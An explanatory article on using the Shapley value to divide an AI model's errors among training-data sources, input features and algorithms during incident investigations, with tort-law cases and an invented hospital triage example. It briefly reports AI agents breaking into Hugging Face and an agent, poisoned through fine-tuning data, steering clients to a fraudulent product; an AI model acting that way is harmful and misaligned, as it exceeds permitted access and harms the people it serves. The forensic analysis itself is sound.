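# Using Shapley values to attribute an AI model's errors to training data and input features after an incident

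## Dividing a loss among several causes: the Shapley value and its axioms

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among several contributors when each one's effect depends on which others are present. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of people can achieve together. Economists use it to split the costs and profits of joint ventures, and machine learning researchers use it to split a model's prediction or error among its training data or input features.

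Suppose a hospital model that ranks patients by urgency has been putting some urgent cases at the back of the queue. Its developer trained it on records from several clinics and labels from an outside contractor. All of these sources had faults, some of which mattered only in combination. An investigator has measured the error and must determine how much of it came from each source. The same problem arises with the model's inputs, such as age or blood pressure, when the investigator wants to know which of them contributed to a wrong ranking.

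People investigate AI incidents mainly to prevent the next one, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, and partly to hold someone to account. In practice, investigations are inconsistent. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, describes what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigations were voluntary and narrow, and they left important questions open. California officials held that the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, and EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The EU's AI Office has since opened its own investigation, but no US federal law clearly requires a company even to report such an event, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*. In October 2026,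 three US agencies published guidance that calls for preserving evidence and analysing root causes. The guidance is voluntary, as Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, and concerns agents in training and evaluation.

Even with a complete record, an investigator would still have to work out how to divide the loss among its causes. Sidhu and colleagues compare the forms that regulators have drafted. On the European Commission's form, the reporter states what went wrong and the likely cause, while the OECD's framework requires the reporter to separate direct causes from contributing factors. Labelling something a "contributing factor" doesn't specify how much it contributed, and when there are several factors, there is no obvious way to assign each a share. Courts have long struggled with this problem in tort law, which covers civil wrongs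 such as negligence, and two economists have worked out how the Shapley value would divide the losses in the courts' hardest cases.

### Players, coalitions and the formula

An investigator divides a loss among players, which may be polluting firms, data sources or input features. N is the set of all n players. A coalition S is any subset of N, treated as present while the other players are absent. The game is a function v that assigns each coalition an amount of harm or error, v(S). Only v(N) describes what actually happened, and the other values are hypothetical. By convention v(∅) = 0, so the total to be divided is the harm beyond what would have occurred with no players present.

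How much a cause adds to the loss depends on what we choose "absent" to mean. In an example from Lando and Schweizer (2021), *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, one polluter adds 375 to the harm compared with lawful emissions, and 975 compared with no emissions.

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that includes it is v(S) − v(S∖{i}), the change in harm when i joins the others in S. A player usually has many different marginal contributions, one for each set of companions. The Shapley share of player i is a weighted average of them all:

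$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N,\; i\in S}\frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

where s is the number of players in S. The weights look arbitrary until one imagines the players joining one at a time, in random order. There are n! orders. Player i completes the coalition S when the other s − 1 members come before it, in any of (s − 1)! arrangements, and the remaining n − s players come after it, in any of (n − s)! arrangements. So the weight is the probability that i finds exactly those companions already there. Shapley described the result in these terms himself. In Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, it is a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

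### A poisoned pond and a car on a mountain

Ferey and Dehez (2016) apply the formula to harms that had more causes than were necessary to produce them, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*. In one case, three firms negligently pour chemicals into a pond where the victim raises salmon. The water becomes lethal above 75 units. Firm 1 pours in 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each. The salmon die, and the loss is d.

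Under the but-for test, the usual legal test of causation, an act caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. This corresponds to the removal effect, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), which is the fall in harm when player i leaves and all the others stay. Without firm 1, the pond holds 60 units and the salmon live, so firm 1's removal effect is d. Removing only firm 2 or only firm 3 leaves 80 units and the salmon still die, so each of these firms has a removal effect of zero. The but-for test therefore puts the entire loss on firm 1, even though its 50 units alone would have been harmless.

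With three players there are six joining orders, few enough to write out.

| Joining order | Units in the pond after each firm joins | Firm that makes the water lethal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 50, 80, 110 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 50, 80, 110 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 30, 80, 110 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 30, 60, 110 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 30, 80, 110 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 30, 60, 110 | 1 |

Adding firm 1 triggers the loss d in four of the six possible orders, while adding firm 2 or firm 3 triggers it in one order each. Their Shapley shares are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of d.

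The other case comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Able, Baker and Charlie, acting independently, each lean on Paul's car, which is parked at a mountain lookout. Their combined force pushes it over the curb and down the mountain, destroying it. Any two of them would have been enough, but one alone would not. If any one of the three had not leaned on the car, the other two would still have destroyed it, so every removal effect is zero and, under the but-for test, none of them caused the loss.

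The formula avoids this because it also counts the smaller coalitions. Able adds nothing alone (weight 1/3), d when joining only Baker (weight 1/6), d when joining only Charlie (weight 1/6), and nothing when both are already pushing (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is d/3, and the same arithmetic gives Baker and Charlie d/3 each.

Legal scholars had already seen that the but-for test fails here. The best-known repair is the NESS test, developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Able and Baker together can move the car, but Baker alone cannot, so Able passes. Baker, Charlie and all three polluters pass for the same reason. But the test is pass-or-fail, so it treats the firm that poured 50 units exactly like the firms that poured 30. Lando and Schweizer point out that NESS and the Shapley value draw on the same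 marginal contributions, but NESS needs only one hypothetical scenario in which the player made the whole difference, while the Shapley value averages over all scenarios. When harm is all-or-nothing and an extra player never reduces it, a player's Shapley share is above zero exactly when the player passes the NESS test, and the size of the share adds a degree to that result.

A cause's Shapley share does not show whether removing that cause would have prevented the harm. In another case that Ferey and Dehez discuss, a bridge fails at a load of 16 units. A train weighs 10, and three people have left weights of 6, 3 and 3 on the bridge. With the train on the bridge, either the heavy weight or the two light ones together are enough to bring it down. Averaging over the six orders gives the person with the heavy weight 2/3 and the others 1/6 each, the same shares as in the pond case. Removing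 firm 1 would have saved the salmon, but the bridge would still have failed without the heavy weight. An investigator who wants to know whether taking out a data source would have prevented the harm therefore has to check the effect of removal separately.

The shares cannot always be read as percentages either, because a share can be negative or larger than the whole loss. Lando and Schweizer describe a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug and a nurse who carelessly fails to give it, which saves the patient's life but leaves the illness untreated. If the missed treatment counts as a loss of 10 and death as a loss of 100, the doctor's error alone would have caused a loss of 100, the nurse's alone 10, and both together 10. Averaging over the two orders gives the doctor a share of 50 and the nurse a share of −40. These add up to the actual loss of 10, as they should, but the doctor's share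 is five times that loss. The same can happen with training data, since one source may offset the damage from another.

### The four axioms

The argument for the formula is based on a few properties that a fair division might have. We write φᵢ(v) for the share that a rule gives to player i in the game v.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total, Σφᵢ(v) = v(N). The word has nothing to do with economic efficiency.
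- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v). Players who make the same difference everywhere get the same share.
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φᵢ(v) = 0. A player who never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Additivity: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) for any two games v and w with the same players. Dividing two losses separately and adding up the results gives the same shares as dividing the combined loss.

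Shapley's 1953 theorem states that the formula above is the only rule with all four properties across all games. (His original list had three axioms, one of which covered both efficiency and the null-player axiom; see the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.) Anyone who accepts the game and the four axioms therefore has to accept the shares, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the game is the right one.

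The axioms fix the shares in a simpler kind of game, where a loss of d occurs only if every member of some group T is present. Players outside T are null players and get zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency requires those shares to add up to d, so each player gets d divided by the size of T. Every game is a sum of such games, some with negative amounts, so additivity fixes the shares in every game. The pond example is the game for {1,2}, plus the game for {1,3}, minus the game for {1,2,3}. Firm 1 gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 of d, and firms 2 and 3 each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

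In the pond example, only additivity rules out the but-for answer, in which firm 1 pays everything. No firm is a null player, and only firms 2 and 3 are symmetric. Efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom therefore allow any split of the loss in which firms 2 and 3 pay the same amount, including one in which they both pay nothing.

Of the four axioms, Ferey and Dehez regard all but additivity as nearly obvious to a lawyer. Efficiency means that the victim recovers the entire damage and no more. The null-player axiom means that nobody pays for a harm they had no part in. A driver who was speeding on a distant highway at the time of an accident would owe nothing, even if he were listed as a player. Symmetry means that equals are treated equally. To support additivity, they cite the Restatement's principle that courts should apportion separable harms separately. Suppose that three polluters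 destroy two fish farms, causing losses of 60 and 40. A and B could each have destroyed the first farm alone, and B and C the second, while A was too far from the second farm to affect it and C too far from the first. Separate settlements charge A 30, B 30 + 20 = 50, and C 20. An additive rule gives the same figures when one court settles both losses together, so nobody gains by splitting or merging lawsuits.

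That is a good argument for adding up real losses, and it also applies to a model's error when the error is a sum over many patients. It is less clear that it justifies the use of additivity in the proof, because the salmon died once and the three simple games that make up the pond example are not three separate harms. Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989) partly addresses this problem. It shows that the axioms single out the Shapley value even when they apply only to the game's subgames (the same case with some players removed) and to sums and differences of these. In the pond example, one subgame is the case in which firm 3 never polluted, where firms 1 and 2 would surely split the loss evenly. An investigator therefore doesn't need views about every conceivable game, but does have to accept that judgments about smaller versions of the incident constrain the answer for the whole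 incident.

The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. The economist Peyton Young showed in 1985 that it is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and what he called marginality, as Napel and Welter (2021) explain in *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*. Marginality means that a player's share depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. This is probably easier to defend than additivity when assigning responsibility, because a firm or a data supplier can fairly object to a larger share when its own effect has not changed.

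### Causation and fault

A lawyer who likes all the axioms may still object to the result for the pond. In a companion article, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) call a division unobjectionable if every group of wrongdoers pays at least the harm it would have caused alone and at most the harm it added to what the others did. They trace the upper limit to a basic rule of tort law, that nobody should pay for more than they caused. In the pond case, firms 2 and 3 each added nothing to what the other two did, so the only unobjectionable division makes firm 1 pay for everything. Ferey and Dehez elsewhere call that same division hardly fair. In the case of Paul's car, no division meets both conditions.

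With Paul's car, the removal effects are all zero, so any rule that divides the whole loss must charge somebody more than their removal effect. In the pond, the removal effects add up to exactly d, so efficiency alone would allow charging each firm its removal effect. The Shapley value gives a different division because it also counts what firms 2 and 3 add to smaller coalitions. Either of them makes the water lethal when only firm 1 has polluted before it.

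The conflict disappears when one injury follows another, as in most of the cases the companion article discusses. In *Webb v Barclays Bank*, an English case from 2001, a bank employee with a vulnerable knee tripped on the bank's badly kept forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the first injury at £53,945 and the amputation, with its consequences, at £112,008. The bank would have caused the first injury on its own. Without the fall, she would not have been the hospital's patient, so the hospital alone would have caused no loss. Because the amputation required both of them, the Shapley value splits that loss evenly, making the bank's total share £109,949 and the hospital's £56,004.

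The court instead found the hospital much more to blame for the amputation and held the bank 25 per cent and the hospital 75 per cent responsible for that part of the loss. This brought the bank's total share to £81,947 and the hospital's to £84,006. Ferey and Dehez show that this division is a weighted Shapley value, which gives up symmetry and assigns each player a weight. When a part of the loss required several players together, they share that part in proportion to their weights. The Restatement's procedure has the same two steps: the damage is first divided by causation as far as possible, and each indivisible part is then apportioned by responsibility.

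The steps draw on different evidence. The game v describes what would have happened, while the weights express a judgment about conduct that cannot be derived from v. In *Webb*, that judgment moved £28,002 from one party to the other, although the facts about causes stayed the same. An ordinary Shapley share, with equal weights, belongs only to the causal step. It may well be the same for a contractor who carelessly mislabelled records and a clinic whose accurate records happened to clash with the rest, so their degrees of responsibility have to be assessed separately.

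### When the coalitions have to be computed

All these legal examples assume that somebody knows v. In the pond example, addition is enough to find it, and in *Webb* it took two valuations. Other cases are harder. When several companies have exposed a worker to asbestos, for example, nobody can observe the illness that a subset of them would have caused. Ferey and Dehez admit this difficulty and suggest using epidemiological models to estimate the expected harm.

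Cartel cases are closer to the situation in machine learning. Under a 2014 EU directive, firms that fixed prices together must share the compensation according to their "relative responsibility for the harm caused". Napel and Welter propose using the Shapley value to calculate each firm's share. They define v(S) as the overcharge a customer would have paid if only the firms in S had colluded while the rest competed. An economist estimates this by fitting a model of the market to observed data and simulating each partial cartel, so the accuracy of the shares depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

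An investigator of an AI incident can often measure v(S) by experiment instead of simulating it. For a set of data sources, the investigator can retrain the model on only those sources and measure its error. For input features, the investigator can run the deployed model with some of the inputs replaced. No such experiment is possible for Paul's car, because nobody can repeat the wreck with only two people pushing. Retraining the model requires that the developer kept the data and the training code, and GovAI recommends that regulators specify what developers must preserve.

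The Shapley value is hard to compute because it requires so many experiments. A set of n players has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions. That is 7 for the three polluters, 15 for four data sources, 1,048,575 for twenty sources, and a 302-digit number for a thousand individual training examples. Each coalition of data sources needs its own training run. Two runs on the same data can also produce different errors, so even a single v(S) is an estimate.

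## Setting up the calculation for an incident

Before running any of these experiments, an investigator has to decide what the players are, which error to measure and on which cases, what replaces an absent player, and how to train the model on a small coalition. These decisions define the game v, and the axioms do not determine any of them.

### An invented incident

Suppose a hospital's triage model has been missing severe cases, and the investigator suspects four data sources. Source A is a batch of records in which a contractor labelled some severe cases as mild. Source B is a vendor's copy of that batch, which the developer bought without noticing it already had the records. Source C is a resampling set, a list of records that the training code draws more often than the rest. It over-represents the kind of patient whose labels are wrong in A and B, so it amplifies those errors, but it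 does no harm when the labels are right. Source D comes from an unrelated clinic.

The investigator measures excess misses, which are the severe cases the model misses per 1,000 beyond the number a model trained on clean data would miss. When a source is absent from a coalition, the investigator replaces it with a clean version. For A, B and D, this is the same records with rechecked labels, and for C it is a plain random draw. The investigator trains the model sixteen times, once for each coalition, including the empty one. The model has 60 excess misses whenever A, B or both are present, and 30 more if C is also present.

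| Coalition without D | v(S) | Same coalition with D | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | D | 0 |
| A | 60 | A, D | 60 |
| B | 60 | B, D | 60 |
| C | 0 | C, D | 0 |
| A, B | 60 | A, B, D | 60 |
| A, C | 90 | A, C, D | 90 |
| B, C | 90 | B, C, D | 90 |
| A, B, C | 90 | A, B, C, D | 90 |

The total to divide is 90, and the Shapley shares are 35 each for A and B, 20 for C and zero for D. Another equally reasonable set-up would have produced different shares.

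### Who the players are

Data sources are the obvious players when several parties supplied the training data. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) treats each data owner as a player and defines a coalition's value as the score of a model trained on its members' pooled data. Treating each training example as a player is the special case in which every owner contributes one example.

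The shares depend on how finely the investigator divides the data. If A and B count as one player because they hold the same records, that player gets 75 misses and C gets 15. When A and B were separate players, they got 70 between them and C got 20. C adds its 30 misses only if it joins after a mislabelled source, which happens in half of the joining orders when there is one such player and in two thirds when there are two. Each set of shares satisfies all four axioms for the game it was calculated from.

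A data supplier could exploit this, as Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) show in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. They prove that, for groups of data drawn from the same distribution, splitting a group in two raises its expected total value if the gains from extra data taper off in a particular way (the third difference of expected performance is positive). In one experiment, they predicted diabetes progression in 442 patients and divided the model's performance among patient groups, which they formed in seven ways using sex, age and body-mass index. Each of the three age groups was the most valuable under at least one grouping.

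The proposed solution is to calculate a share for every record and add up the shares in each group. This is the only method that satisfies group versions of the four axioms plus a fifth, faithfulness, under which a group's value does not depend on how the other data are grouped. It removes one arbitrary choice but requires coalitions of a few records, which nobody would normally train a model on. It also seems less suitable when a single decision put the fault into a whole batch, as with source A, because somebody could then have checked or rejected the batch as a whole.

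If only data sources are players, efficiency assigns them the entire error and leaves none for the developer's choice of algorithm. Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Who's responsible?*, therefore add the learning algorithm as a player, in a method they call Extended Shapley. When the algorithm is absent, a benchmark algorithm trains on the same data instead. With n data points in N, the algorithm's share is

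$$\phi_{\text{alg}}=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\frac{s!\,(n-s)!}{(n+1)!}\,\bigl[v_{\text{alg}}(S)-v_{\text{bench}}(S)\bigr]$$

The learning algorithm's share is the gap in performance between it and a benchmark algorithm, averaged over training sets of every size, so an algorithm identical to the benchmark gets zero. Only this method satisfies a set of five axioms. Four are adapted from the usual Shapley axioms, and the fifth requires the algorithm and a data point to get equal shares if adding either has the same effect.

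In one example of Extended Shapley, the training data have the wrong labels for one subgroup. A simple linear benchmark still classifies every test case correctly, while a more flexible algorithm learns the wrong labels and gets only 80 per cent right. The 20-point loss required both the bad labels and an algorithm flexible enough to learn them. Extended Shapley attributes part of the loss to the algorithm and the rest to the data.

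The result depends heavily on the benchmark. Yona and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to recognise gender from 1,000 face images, of which 21 per cent showed women and 5 per cent black people. It was 22.9 percentage points more accurate on white men than on black women. Using a perfectly fair classifier as the benchmark, they attributed 22.1 points of this gap to the algorithm and only 0.8 to the data. But that benchmark stays fair whatever data it is trained on, so using it shifts blame from the data to the algorithm. They suggest a constant classifier as the benchmark, but one that always answered "man" would be right about every man and wrong about every woman, so a coin toss would fit better. The logistic regression also worked on features from a network pre-trained on more than 200,000 other face images, so any bias in those images is attributed to the algorithm.

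When a model's performance has dropped, the players can be changes in its circumstances. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) treats each shift in the data distribution as a player and divides the change in performance between two environments among the shifts. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, extend the idea to any aggregate figure. In their example, the success rate of an online service falls from 50 of 70 requests (71.4 per cent) to 100 of 150 (66.7 per cent), even though it rises in both data centres, from 40 of 50 to 45 of 50 in one and from 10 of 20 to 55 of 100 in the other. The overall rate falls because the weaker centre now handles most of the requests.

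Zhou and colleagues treat each count in each centre as a player. A count takes its new value when it is in the coalition and keeps its old value when it is not. Some coalitions are impossible. For example, if only the second centre's successes take their new value, the service has 95 successes in 70 requests. An investigator can avoid this by making the volumes one player and the success rates the other. The change in volumes then accounts for −12.4 points and the better rates for +7.6, which add up to the actual fall of 4.8 points. A triage model's misses can likewise rise because the hospital starts admitting different patients, even if the model is as good as before with each kind.

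### Which error, on which cases

A triage model can miss severe cases or raise false alarms. The calculation for the invented incident includes only misses, so a source that caused only false alarms would get a share of zero. To include both, the investigator can calculate each source's shares of the misses and of the false alarms separately, then take a weighted sum. Because Shapley values are linear, a stronger property than additivity, this gives the same result as calculating the shares directly from the weighted sum of the two errors. The investigator still has to choose the weights by judging how bad each type of error is.

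Many common measures are not weighted sums of this kind, and the rankings they produce can differ greatly. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) ranked training examples from several public datasets by their Shapley shares, once using accuracy and once using the F1 score. The F1 score combines the proportion of real cases that a model finds with the proportion of its alarms that are correct. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.95 on the Breast dataset, −0.19 on Titanic and −0.47 on Credit. On Credit, examples that ranked high by one measure tended to rank low by the other.

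They conclude that the rankings are unreliable when equally valid measures produce conflicting rankings like these. They also propose a robustness score, based on how far the weights can shift between two basic measures before a given number of examples swap places in the ranking. Computing the score requires no further training once the shares are available. An investigator has an easier task than someone pricing data in general, because the harm that prompted the investigation usually shows which error matters.

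The choice of test cases also affects the Shapley values. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) kept the training data and model the same but added random noise to the features of the validation cases used to score the model. The values of the training examples moved towards zero on a synthetic dataset and six real ones, including speech, text and credit-card data. The values also became less spread out, and fewer were positive.

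The model classifies each case by the labels of the five most similar training examples. Noise moves a validation case slightly, so different training examples become its nearest neighbours and get the credit for its classification. Near the boundary between two classes, this mostly makes positive and negative contributions cancel out. Further from the boundary, it mainly reduces the number of examples with a positive value. The values still add up to the model's performance (the efficiency property), so their average falls when the model does worse on noisy cases.

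An investigator who scores a triage model on badly recorded or deliberately blurred patient data could therefore conclude that no source stands out, when the problem is in the test cases. Shen and colleagues can correct most of the distortion, but only by using the spread of the values and the proportion of positive values from the clean cases, which someone with only the noisy records does not know. The mechanism depends on nearest neighbours, so other kinds of model may react differently.

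### What replaces an absent player

As in Lando and Schweizer's pollution example, the investigator has to choose what "absent" means for training data. If the investigator replaces absent sources with clean data, v(S) measures the harm caused by faults in the sources. Leaving absent sources out altogether would make v(S) measure the effect of having those data at all. Most of the labels in source A may well be right, so A could reduce the error compared with having no data, and its share of the error would then be negative.

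Investigators can use clean data as the reference when they want to know how much harm a fault did, or leave sources out when they want to know whether the developer should have used them. Using clean data takes more work because somebody has to recheck the labels. Choosing a reference is even harder for input features. Every patient has some blood pressure, for example, so the calculation can't simply leave it out.

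For changes over time, the natural reference is an earlier period, but a single period may be unusual, so Zhou and colleagues also let the analyst average the shares over many reference periods. In their analysis of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, they use the men's figures as the reference for the women's. The overall admission rate was 14.2 percentage points lower for women, and department A accounts for the largest share of this gap, 6.8 points. But the department admitted 82 per cent of its female applicants and 62 per cent of its male applicants. Its share is large mainly because few women applied to a department that admitted most applicants, so the share is not evidence of discrimination there.

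### Training on a small coalition

When absent sources are left out, some coalitions may contain too little data for training. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) describes an analyst who fits a regression by ordinary least squares to 1,000 records with 100 input variables. (Semivalues are a family of rules that includes the Shapley value.) Least squares has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records, so the analyst needs a special rule for coalitions that small. One option is ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and works with few records. Another is to give these coalitions the same value as the empty one, on the grounds that nobody would act on so little data.

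Both rules produce the same model on the full data. But the Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, so about a tenth of the weight in each record's share falls on coalitions where the rule matters. An analyst may not notice the choice, because OpenDataVal, a software package for valuing data, ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default.

The weight on small coalitions can reverse a comparison between algorithms. When Yona and colleagues predicted ovarian cancer, logistic regression was right in 71.9 per cent of cases and a random forest in 69.0 per cent. But with logistic regression as the benchmark, the random forest still got a positive share because it did better on smaller training sets.

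A small-coalition rule can also assign errors to a source that had no effect on them. Suppose the investigator of the triage model leaves absent sources out, decides that one source is too little to train on, and sets v to 0 for each source alone, while the other values in the table stay the same. D now appears to add 60 misses when it joins A or B alone, but only because it brings the coalition up to the minimum size. D's share rises from 0 to 10 and C's from 20 to 30, while A and B fall to 25 each. This doesn't violate the null-player axiom, because D is no longer a null player in the changed game.

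Lee and colleagues suggest padding small coalitions to the minimum size with uninformative data, such as records with shuffled labels. Replacing absent sources with clean versions makes padding unnecessary, because every coalition then has the full amount of data.

### How an analyst can choose the result

Diehl and Wilson call a collection of equally defensible games an "ambiguity set". The games in a set have in common everything that the original task determines, such as which model is best, and differ in details that it leaves open. Diehl and Wilson study three such sets. In the first, the games use different rules for small coalitions. In the second, they transform the same score in different ways, for example by taking the square root of the squared error, which leaves the ranking of models unchanged. In the third, they penalize false positives by different amounts.

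Diehl and Wilson calculated the highest and lowest share that each record could get within a set of games, on three classification and two regression tasks. On the credit data, they varied the size below which a coalition counts as untrained, up to a tenth of the dataset. For the median record, the highest and lowest shares differed by about five times the average share, and for some records by up to fifteen times. Across all the datasets and sets of games, the choice of game determined whether a filter that drops only the lowest-ranked 10 per cent would remove a given record for between 2 and 5 per cent of records. These figures are for single records. The shares of a few large sources may be steadier, but the example of source D shows that they can change too.

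A biased analyst can exploit this without falsifying anything. They can calculate the shares under every defensible game, pick the one that suits their client, and present good reasons for it. Diehl and Wilson show that this search takes little computation. A Shapley share is an average over coalition sizes, so the analyst can train on a sample of coalitions of each size once and reuse the results for every possible size threshold. Choosing the relative weight of false positives is even easier. Because Shapley values are linear, the client's total share changes linearly with that weight, so the best weight for the client is always at one end of the defensible range. A check of the arithmetic would find no mistake, and the shares would satisfy all four axioms.

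The removal effect is harder to manipulate, because the rules for small coalitions usually do not affect it and transforming the score does not change how it ranks the players. But it can be zero for every cause of the harm, as with Paul's car.

### Fixing the game in advance

The best protection is to fix the game in writing before anyone sees a share, and then to repeat the calculation under the plausible alternatives. The written plan should specify the players, the error measure, the test cases, the reference condition, the training code with all its settings, any rule for small coalitions, and the list of alternatives. Diehl and Wilson cite a 2021 study of chest X-rays by Tang and colleagues as a good example because it repeated the valuation with other model architectures and test sets. Many analysts don't repeat the calculation, probably because running it even once takes a lot of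 computation.

With four sources, the amount of training is manageable. If the investigator keeps all sixteen models, they can try another error measure or set of test cases without any new training. They can also merge A and B without new training, since the table already contains the necessary values. Changing the reference condition or training procedure can require up to sixteen new training runs.

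The investigator can then report a range for each share. Across the three games tried so far, C's share is 15, 20 or 30, and A and B together get between 50 and 75. In every game, the mislabelled records therefore account for more than half of the 90 excess misses, a much safer claim than any single figure. But the range covers only the alternatives someone thought of, so the parties who stand to lose from the result should be able to propose others.

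Publishing the value of every coalition along with the shares also helps, because readers cannot recover those values from the shares. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) gives a family of three-player games in which every share is zero, even though the three pairs of players can have any values. With the full table, other people can regroup the players and check the result.

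### What each level of access allows

An investigator can use only games whose coalitions they can run. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. White-box access covers the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced the model. Grey-box access covers records of the model's use, such as logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool-call traces, but not the weights or training data. With black-box access, the investigator sees only inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour.

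| Access | Typical investigator | Possible players | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's developer | Data sources, training examples, the learning algorithm, input features | Cost of retraining |
| Grey-box | A company using another firm's model | Prompts, retrieved documents, tools, input features | Records and documents change after the incident |
| Black-box | An outside regulator | Input features, if the model still accepts queries | The provider may have changed the model |

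Investigators often have only partial access to the model and its training data. Someone who has the weights but not the training data can vary the input features but cannot retrain the model without source A. If the hospital in the invented incident had bought its triage model, it could not fill in the coalition table or establish the total of 90, which comes from a comparison with a model trained on clean data. It could still divide a rise in misses between changes in its patients and changes in the model's performance, because that requires only counts from its own records.

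Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an AI agent that steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider has white-box access and links the behaviour to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that such attributions are often approximate in large models and are indicators rather than proof. The firm has grey-box access and finds that a suspicious entry in the agent's document store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. This result gives the value of only one coalition in the game. The entry could still have contributed together with the fine-tuning data, just as source C adds misses only when A or B is present.

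A regulator with black-box access may have to build a surrogate, a model that imitates the original's answers. The axioms then hold for the surrogate's game, and the shares add up to the surrogate's error, which may differ from the deployed model's. Even direct queries may reach a newer version than the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped record that links an observed behaviour to the exact model version and settings that produced it. Without such a record, a regulator usually cannot verify that the v(N) they measured belongs to the model that caused the incident.

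## Dividing an error among training data sources

After defining the game, the investigator divides the error in four steps: group the training data into players, retrain the model on each coalition, score every model on the same incident cases, and average each player's marginal contributions. In the invented incident, the investigator has already done the first three steps, and the table of sixteen coalitions shows the results.

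The four sources can be added in 24 orders. Source D never changes the error, so its position doesn't affect the other sources' contributions, and the six orders of A, B and C are enough to calculate the Shapley values.

| Joining order | Misses A adds | Misses B adds | Misses C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
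| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 20 |

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the 90 excess misses. A and B are interchangeable, so symmetry requires them to have equal shares, and D gets 0 under the null-player axiom. These three axioms leave open only how much of the 90 goes to C, which additivity determines.

Additivity also shortens the calculation. The game is the sum of two simpler ones. In the first, 60 misses occur whenever A or B is present. Whichever of the two joins first adds all 60, so they get 30 each. In the second, 30 more misses occur only when C is present together with A or B. This game has the same structure as the poisoned pond, with C in the place of firm 1, which needed either of the other firms to make the water lethal. C therefore gets 2/3 of the 30 misses, or 20, and A and B get 1/6 each, or 5. Adding the two games again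 gives 35 for A, 35 for B and 20 for C.

The split is more informative than the totals because it shows that, of A's 35 misses, 30 come from the wrong labels and 5 from the amplification that also required C. But these figures do not count particular patients. If the model misses a patient whenever A or B is present, each source gets half of that miss, and B's share is a sum of such fractions.

### Data Shapley

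Researchers had been using the Shapley value to explain predictions by their input features for several years before they applied it to training data. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, were among the first to treat the data as players. They wanted to work out how to compensate people for their data. In an early version of the paper, *What is your data worth?* (2019), their example is 1,000 patients whose medical histories train a model of heart disease. They therefore divide the model's performance among the data, and data that lower it get a negative value. An investigator who divides the error instead gets the same numbers with the opposite sign.

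Ghorbani and Zou derive the formula, up to a constant multiple, from symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity, but these three axioms are not enough to single it out. The removal effect, which Ghorbani and Zou reject as inequitable, also satisfies all three. Only efficiency, the requirement that the shares add up to the total, rules it out. An investigator who wants to call the shares the only fair ones therefore has to argue for that requirement.

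With thousands of examples as players, nobody can train on every coalition, so Ghorbani and Zou average over a random sample of joining orders. To test the resulting values, they flipped 600 of the 3,000 labels in a set of spam and non-spam emails, and mislabelled 100 of 1,000 flower photographs and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothes. When they inspected the examples from lowest value to highest, the wrong labels turned up early in all three sets. Ranking the examples by removal effect worked reasonably well for the flowers, but for the emails and clothes it did about as badly as inspecting them at random.

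Someone cleaning a dataset needs only a good ranking, because it shows where to look first. A good ranking is weaker support for the claim that one supplier accounts for 35 of 90 misses, because the experiments did not test the size of the shares.

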